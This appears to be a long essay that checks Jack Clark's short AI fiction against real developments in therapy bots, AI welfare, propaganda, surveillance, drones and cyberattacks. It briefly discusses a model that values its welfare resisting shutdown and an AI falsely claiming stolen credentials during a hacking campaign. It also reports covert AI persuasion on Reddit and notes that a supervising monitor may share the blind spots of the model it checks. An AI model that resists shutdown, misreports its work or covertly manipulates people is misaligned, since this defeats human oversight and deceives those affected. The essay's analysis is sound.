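The first part already happens, if "therapist" includes a general chatbot that someone confides in. Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use them for paperwork. The second part exists in a weaker form. OpenAI runs software that checks conversations for signs of distress and can pass a sensitive one to a more careful model, but it doesn't review a whole course of treatment as a clinical supervisor would. In the Dartmouth trial, people supervised Therabot by checking its messages after it sent them.

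The tale's thousands of auditors are still fictional. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians about ChatGPT's answers, but a company can ignore its consultants, and outsiders can't see what the consultants saw. The tale's arrangement is appealing because it focuses scarce human attention on the supervising machine and leaves the private conversations to machines. It works only if the second machine detects the first one's mistakes. If both came from the same company and were prone to missing the same problems, the record the auditors checked might not show any.

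### What people owe to machines

The early tales are more concerned with lonely machines than with lonely people. In issue 31, set in Barcelona in 2020, a technician tends the servers of an AI that explores mathematics, and wonders whether it gets lonely out there. In issue 38, set in 2045, scientists watch robots compete for light in a bunker. Some tear another robot apart for its components, and the scientists take bets on how many will be left. Clark ends on the victim's core, ignored as its battery runs down. He was already using fiction to grapple with machine consciousness in these early issues.

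One tale on this subject can already be checked. It appeared in issue 376, in June 2024, and is a marketing email that an AI company sends in 2026. The listed improvements to its product include less humour and a fix for a "talk back" bug, which made the system ask to be excused from some requests. Clark was right that companies would announce personality changes as product news. But his own company, Anthropic, presented a similar behaviour as a feature in August 2025, when it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users.

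Issue 388, from October 2024, has the fullest treatment of the Sentience Accords, a fictional treaty that also appears in the tale set in 2033. The issue's tale is set in 2030 and reads like an extract from the treaty. The treaty sorts AI systems into five levels of consciousness, and only systems in the lowest two can be released freely. Clark says the tale was inspired by dreams of windowless rooms, styrofoam coffee cups and people hammering out policy.

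| Rule in the tale | Nearest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free release for the lowest two levels | No government asks about consciousness before a release |
| Safety authorities test level-four systems before release | British and US institutes test some models for danger, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Monitoring of a level-four system's welfare | Anthropic assesses the welfare of some of its own models |
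| No release at level five, and only a few government bodies and their partners may run the system | Companies hold back some strong models, usually by their own choice |

The treaty's design resembles a policy Anthropic published in 2023, which sorts models into numbered safety levels with stricter precautions at each step. Clark seems to have kept the levels but replaced danger with consciousness, which is far harder to measure. Testers can check whether a model helps someone make a weapon. The best-known attempt to assess consciousness is a 2023 checklist by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who took 14 indicators from scientific theories and found no strong candidate among the systems of the time. They did not offer a way to turn the indicators into five grades. The treaty would also give companies a motive to cheat, because a system that convincingly denied having feelings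 would be easier to sell.

Actual policy is more limited and comes mainly from one company. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the rule is a precaution. It restricts users very little, which is a good reason to have it even if the chance that Claude can suffer is small.

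Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, disagrees. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. The ban itself is an instruction to users, so this is a weak objection to it. The objection applies better to Anthropic's training, because the document that sets out Claude's values discusses Claude's possible wellbeing at some length. A model that cares about its own welfare has at least one more reason to resist being switched off, though experiments are needed to find out whether it would act on that reason. Suleyman is also more confident than the evidence justifies that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

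Legislators who have taken up the subject have mostly moved away from the treaty's approach. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals, rivers and other things. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic persons", a status that would have made advanced robots responsible for damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed it. No country lets an AI system bring a case in its own name. None of this rules out the Accords, since a state can protect something without making it a person, as it does with laws against animal cruelty.

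The tale is not due until the end of 2030. It should count as having happened if, at that point, at least two governments have signed an agreement that ranks AI systems by evidence of consciousness, a public body has assigned real systems to the ranks, and a system's rank decides whether a company may release it. If one country did this alone, or if several agreed to monitor welfare without any ranks, the verdict would be "happened in part". A treaty that ranked systems by how dangerous they are would not count, even if it had five levels. Even a partial match looks unlikely in four years.

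## Tales of AI in propaganda, spying and war

Clark's tale in issue 28, published on 6 February 2017, is set in 2023 and follows a professional spambot hunter whose search has led to a cybercafe in Ankara. In the story, bots have been able to learn from conversation since about 2018. They argue with strangers online for months, learning about them and winning their trust, then send them propaganda, viruses and scams. The attacks wipe out the value of many listed social media companies. People grow warier and post pictures and videos to persuade each other that they are human, but the bots learn from these too.

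The hunter tries to find the people who control each swarm. This has been difficult lately, and the hunter wonders whether some swarms have stopped taking human orders. The last line mentions an election next year.

### Bots that earn trust

A bot had already learned from strangers in March 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist language from Twitter users within a day and the company shut it down. Companies now usually keep a model fixed while people use it, then train a new one, partly on old conversations. Many chatbots also keep notes on each user. This learning is slower and more controlled than in the tale, so the verdict is "happened in part".

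Bots that win people's trust to steal from them appeared later. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and steer readers towards cryptocurrency sites. These bots were easy to catch because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. Frauds that take weeks of friendly chat still depended on people, many of them held captive in South-East Asian scam compounds.

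Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) and concluded that scam organisations now use language models widely. They also ran a week-long experiment in which volunteers chatted with people and with an AI system without knowing which was which. When the chat partner finally made a request, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the humans. This is good evidence for the tale's basic idea, though a week is much shorter than the year of arguing that Clark imagined.

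The social media companies were not ruined. Facebook's shares cost about $132 when the tale came out and about $354 at the end of 2023. Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in 2022, complaining that it had more spambots than it admitted, but he paid the agreed $54.20 a share, about three times the 2017 price. Twitter lost much of its value afterwards, mainly because advertisers disliked how Musk ran it.

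Clark had made a similar mistake three weeks earlier, in issue 25. In that issue's tale, set in 2019, a marketer builds a fake celebrity because bots have made ordinary internet advertising almost worthless. Facebook's advertising revenue actually rose from about $27 billion in 2016 to about $70 billion in 2019. Fraudsters can even be a large source of advertising revenue. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

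Some people did start proving that they were human. In July 2023, after two years of trials, a company that Sam Altman co-founded officially launched Worldcoin, which scans people's irises for this purpose. That October X, formerly Twitter, began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year to deter bots. But most people never did anything like this, so the forecast came only partly true.

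The tale's most accurate guess is a research tool, the synthetic social network where the hunter keeps captured bots and has them talk to simulated people. In 2020, three years before the tale's date, Facebook engineers described almost the same thing, a closed version of the site in which some bots play scammers and others play their victims.

Swarms that take no orders had not appeared by 2023. Even in 2025, when Anthropic exposed a network of more than 100 fake political personas, people were running it for paying clients. The operators let Claude decide when each account should comment, like or share, but the clients still chose the politics. On Moltbook, investigators had the opposite problem to the hunter's, because they kept finding people behind the supposed machines.

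The bots in the tale still depend on people for a few software updates. A program that would need people even less now exists as a prototype, although someone still has to release it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines, then runs those models on the machines' own graphics processors.

Such swarms did not decide the elections of 2024. Meta said that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated that year. The best-known American case was a phone call, ordered by a human political consultant, in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Clark had foreseen this kind of fake in his news items rather than his fiction. In *Import AI Newsletter 40*, from 2017, he described a startup that could imitate a voice from a minute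 of speech, and predicted that "Propaganda will never be the same."

### How far a bot can change a mind

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried something close to the tale on Reddit. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with them and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

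The researchers' draft reported that about 18% of the personalised comments and 17% of the generic ones earned deltas, several times the usual rate. Nobody voiced a suspicion that the accounts were machines. But tailoring comments to the reader barely helped, although the tale emphasises how much the bots learn about people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues also found only small gains from personalisation in a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain.

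The forum's moderators learned of the test only after it had ended. They objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the test "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers did not randomly assign humans and machines to answer the same posts, and because a delta records that someone conceded a point, which they may have forgotten a month later.

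Better evidence that machines can out-argue people came in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The bots' skill is now well supported, but their patience may not help much.

In November 2026 Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

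Some of this gap probably reflects how much argument people heard. A chatbot that argues only when an economic policy comes up may rarely do so, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may ignore its asides. In an open conversation, the person pays attention to the argument throughout. A shift of one point could still decide a very close vote if millions of people used the same chatbot, but changing someone's opinion about one policy may not change their vote.

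The bots in Ankara combine the two methods, hiding that they are bots but arguing openly. These experiments suggest that most of the persuasion would come from the open arguing. A propagandist who believed them would start as many arguments as possible just before the election rather than spend a year making friends. The hard part would be getting people to take part, because most don't go online to be persuaded by strangers about issues such as tariffs.

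Slow trust-building makes more sense for fraud than for propaganda, because a thief doesn't need to change anyone's opinions and can wait for one click or payment. Clark's tale treats laundering ideas and stealing money as stages of the same process, but there is much better evidence for this patient approach in theft.

### Chips that fall like snow

A week after the Ankara tale, Clark published a story set at an embassy in Beijing in 2025. Before dawn in midwinter, drones drop thousands of tiny listening chips on the building. Staff go round with vacuum cleaners and tiny mops, but more chips keep falling. Each chip switches on its microphone when it detects certain phrases. The chips have plastic barbs that catch on trouser legs, so people carry the indoor ones back outside, where other drones collect their data. This happens in every major city in the developed world, and people call the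 chips "State Dust".

There is no public record of anyone doing this to an embassy, let alone to every major city, so this part of the story did not come true. Spy agencies keep secrets, but this method would be hard to hide because it leaves equipment all over the floor.

The power supply is one obvious obstacle. A battery a millimetre thick, with the same area as the University of Michigan chip that apparently inspired the tale, would hold about 0.0036 watt-hours, assuming a good lithium battery stores half a watt-hour per cubic centimetre. That would run the chip for about twelve hours, even with no microphone or radio to power. The chips would have to sleep nearly all the time and still detect the right phrase.

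The closest real device is a sensor that engineers at the University of Washington modelled on dandelion seeds. Vikram Iyer and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that a drone could drop these 30-milligram devices and a breeze would carry them up to 100 metres. The sensors measured temperature, humidity and light, and sent the readings up to 60 metres. They had no microphone, and they ran on sunlight without a battery, so they would be of little use for spying at night.

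Spies also have an easier option, which is to hack diplomats' phones. A phone has a better microphone than a device the size of a speck of dust, and its owner keeps it charged. In 2021 Apple warned at least nine US State Department employees, most of them working in or on Uganda, that someone had hacked their iPhones with spyware from the Israeli firm NSO.

The tale's other idea was a much better forecast. Clark wrote that enough tiny fragments would eventually make sense, but only to a machine. Two months later the Pentagon started Project Maven, which was meant to help analysts sift imagery and video from thousands of sensors, according to the Hoover Institution. During the strikes on Iran, Fortune (2026) reported that the American war room used AI mainly to analyse large amounts of information quickly.

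An even closer match is the reported surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, had stored recordings of millions of these calls on Microsoft's servers and used AI to help search such material. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month. The recordings came from the phone network rather than from devices dropped from the sky.

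This part of the tale therefore happened by the date. It deserves only modest credit as a forecast, since Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 how much data American and British agencies were collecting, and they obviously planned to use software to help analyze it.

Clark was also too confident that more data would produce a clear picture. In *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux imagines a Ukrainian artillery commander whose two targeting programs disagree about which target matters most. Both programs draw on the same stream of reports on enemy positions, more than 600,000 a month. Neither explains its choice, and the commander has a few minutes to decide.

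### Drones that finish an attack

None of the sixteen tales in issues 21 to 30 and 35 to 40 shows people at war. The only fight in them is the robots' ambush in the bunker, set in 2045. The 2018 tale about propaganda bots and birds is closer to war than it first appears, because an army has put the bots in a disputed zone and one of their slogans is "Join the winged strike battalion today!"

The joke is that military machines keep working after their purpose has gone, as landmines do. It Can Think's *Automating the Kill Chain* describes mines as crude autonomous weapons that kill people for decades after a war.

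Outside his fiction, Clark made a clearer forecast about combat. After drones hit two Saudi oil facilities, Clark (2019) predicted in *Import AI 164* that "in a few years" AI would make such drones more manoeuvrable and probably harder to track and destroy. In the same issue, he imagined that the US, Russia and China might want the option to remove human control from weapons if combat became too fast for people.

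Ukraine is the best place to check the forecast about drones. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact, so engineers have added software that can finish the flight. The usual division of labour in 2025 was this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choose the area and launch the drone | A person |
| Fly to the area | Usually a person, sometimes software that navigates by camera |
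| Find a target | A person watching video, sometimes with software marking likely targets |
| Decide to attack | A person |
| Steer the last few hundred metres | Software, after a person locks on to the target |

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If so, one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. An improvement is believable, since a drone that navigates by itself no longer needs the link that jamming breaks. The exact figures are less reliable, because they come from people close to the programme, and crews may save their better drones for easier conditions.

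Wartime figures can differ widely, as they did after Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, and that software took over when some drones lost their signal. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit perhaps 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.

In January 2026 Ukraine's government said drones had made nearly 820,000 video-confirmed hits in the previous year. Video is stronger evidence than pilots' reports, but units earn points towards new equipment for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to overcount. The total also does not separate hits by AI-guided drones from hits by drones that people flew all the way to the target.

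Drones that work together remain much rarer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones that automatically coordinated the timing of their strikes. A person still approved the attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours in an interview the next month that front-line drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not cooperate. He expected a shift to swarms over the next several decades.

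Clark's prediction that drones would become more autonomous has come true, though it took six years, which may be longer than the "few" he predicted. His reason for worrying about it is only partly right. Software makes drones harder to stop by jamming, but many get through because they are cheap and numerous.

Some weapons have operated without human supervision after launch since the 1980s, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A missile that homes in on a radar, for example, can't detect whether the radar is on top of a school. Libyan forces may have gone further in 2020 with drones able to pick their own targets, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons (LAWS)*, but nobody has publicly established that the drones did so.

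In August 2026, Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* still described the next step as drones that choose whom to attack after a person activates them. The US military was already boasting about how much AI had sped up its strikes on Iran. TechCentral's *How AI is transforming the machinery of war* (2026) reports a former Israeli agent's claim that the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader took sixty seconds. That figure is little evidence of how much machines decided, since a one-minute attack can follow months of planning.

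Clark also imagined that the great powers would keep the option of removing human control, and this has partly happened. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot. Competition could weaken even this requirement, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Scharre warned Rodriguez of "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them, much as trading programs can crash a stock market.

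In February 2026 the Pentagon's partnership with Clark's own company, Anthropic, collapsed because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI quickly signed its own deal. In the Beijing tale, by contrast, nobody who makes the chips has any say in how the state uses them.

### The attack the early tales left out

Software is often vulnerable in the early tales, but AI never finds the weakness. In Clark's moonbase tale, from January 2017, attackers bug the base's software before anyone installs it. They later hide a virus in the timing of routine logistics messages, and it torments the base's AI with moral dilemmas until the AI starts moving oxygen between airlocks. In issue 35, an office worker learns which small actions fool an AI system that influences promotions, and uses them to gain power. The Ankara bots also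 spread viruses, but nothing suggests they discover the flaws those viruses exploit.

This omission is surprising because the idea was already in the news. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. In 2018 Clark described a related danger in *Import AI #99*, software that analyzed successful fraudulent web addresses and generated new ones to evade automatic filters.

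AI attacks on software have since become a bigger practical problem than listening dust. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group's operators stepped in at a handful of points, such as deciding which data to take. The attacks broke into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work.

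Defenders use the same ability, which leaves them with more flaws to sort through. By mid-November 2026 people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but defenders still have to work out which ones to repair first. The moonbase in Clark's story has just one infected system, and the astronauts expect rebuilding it to take weeks.
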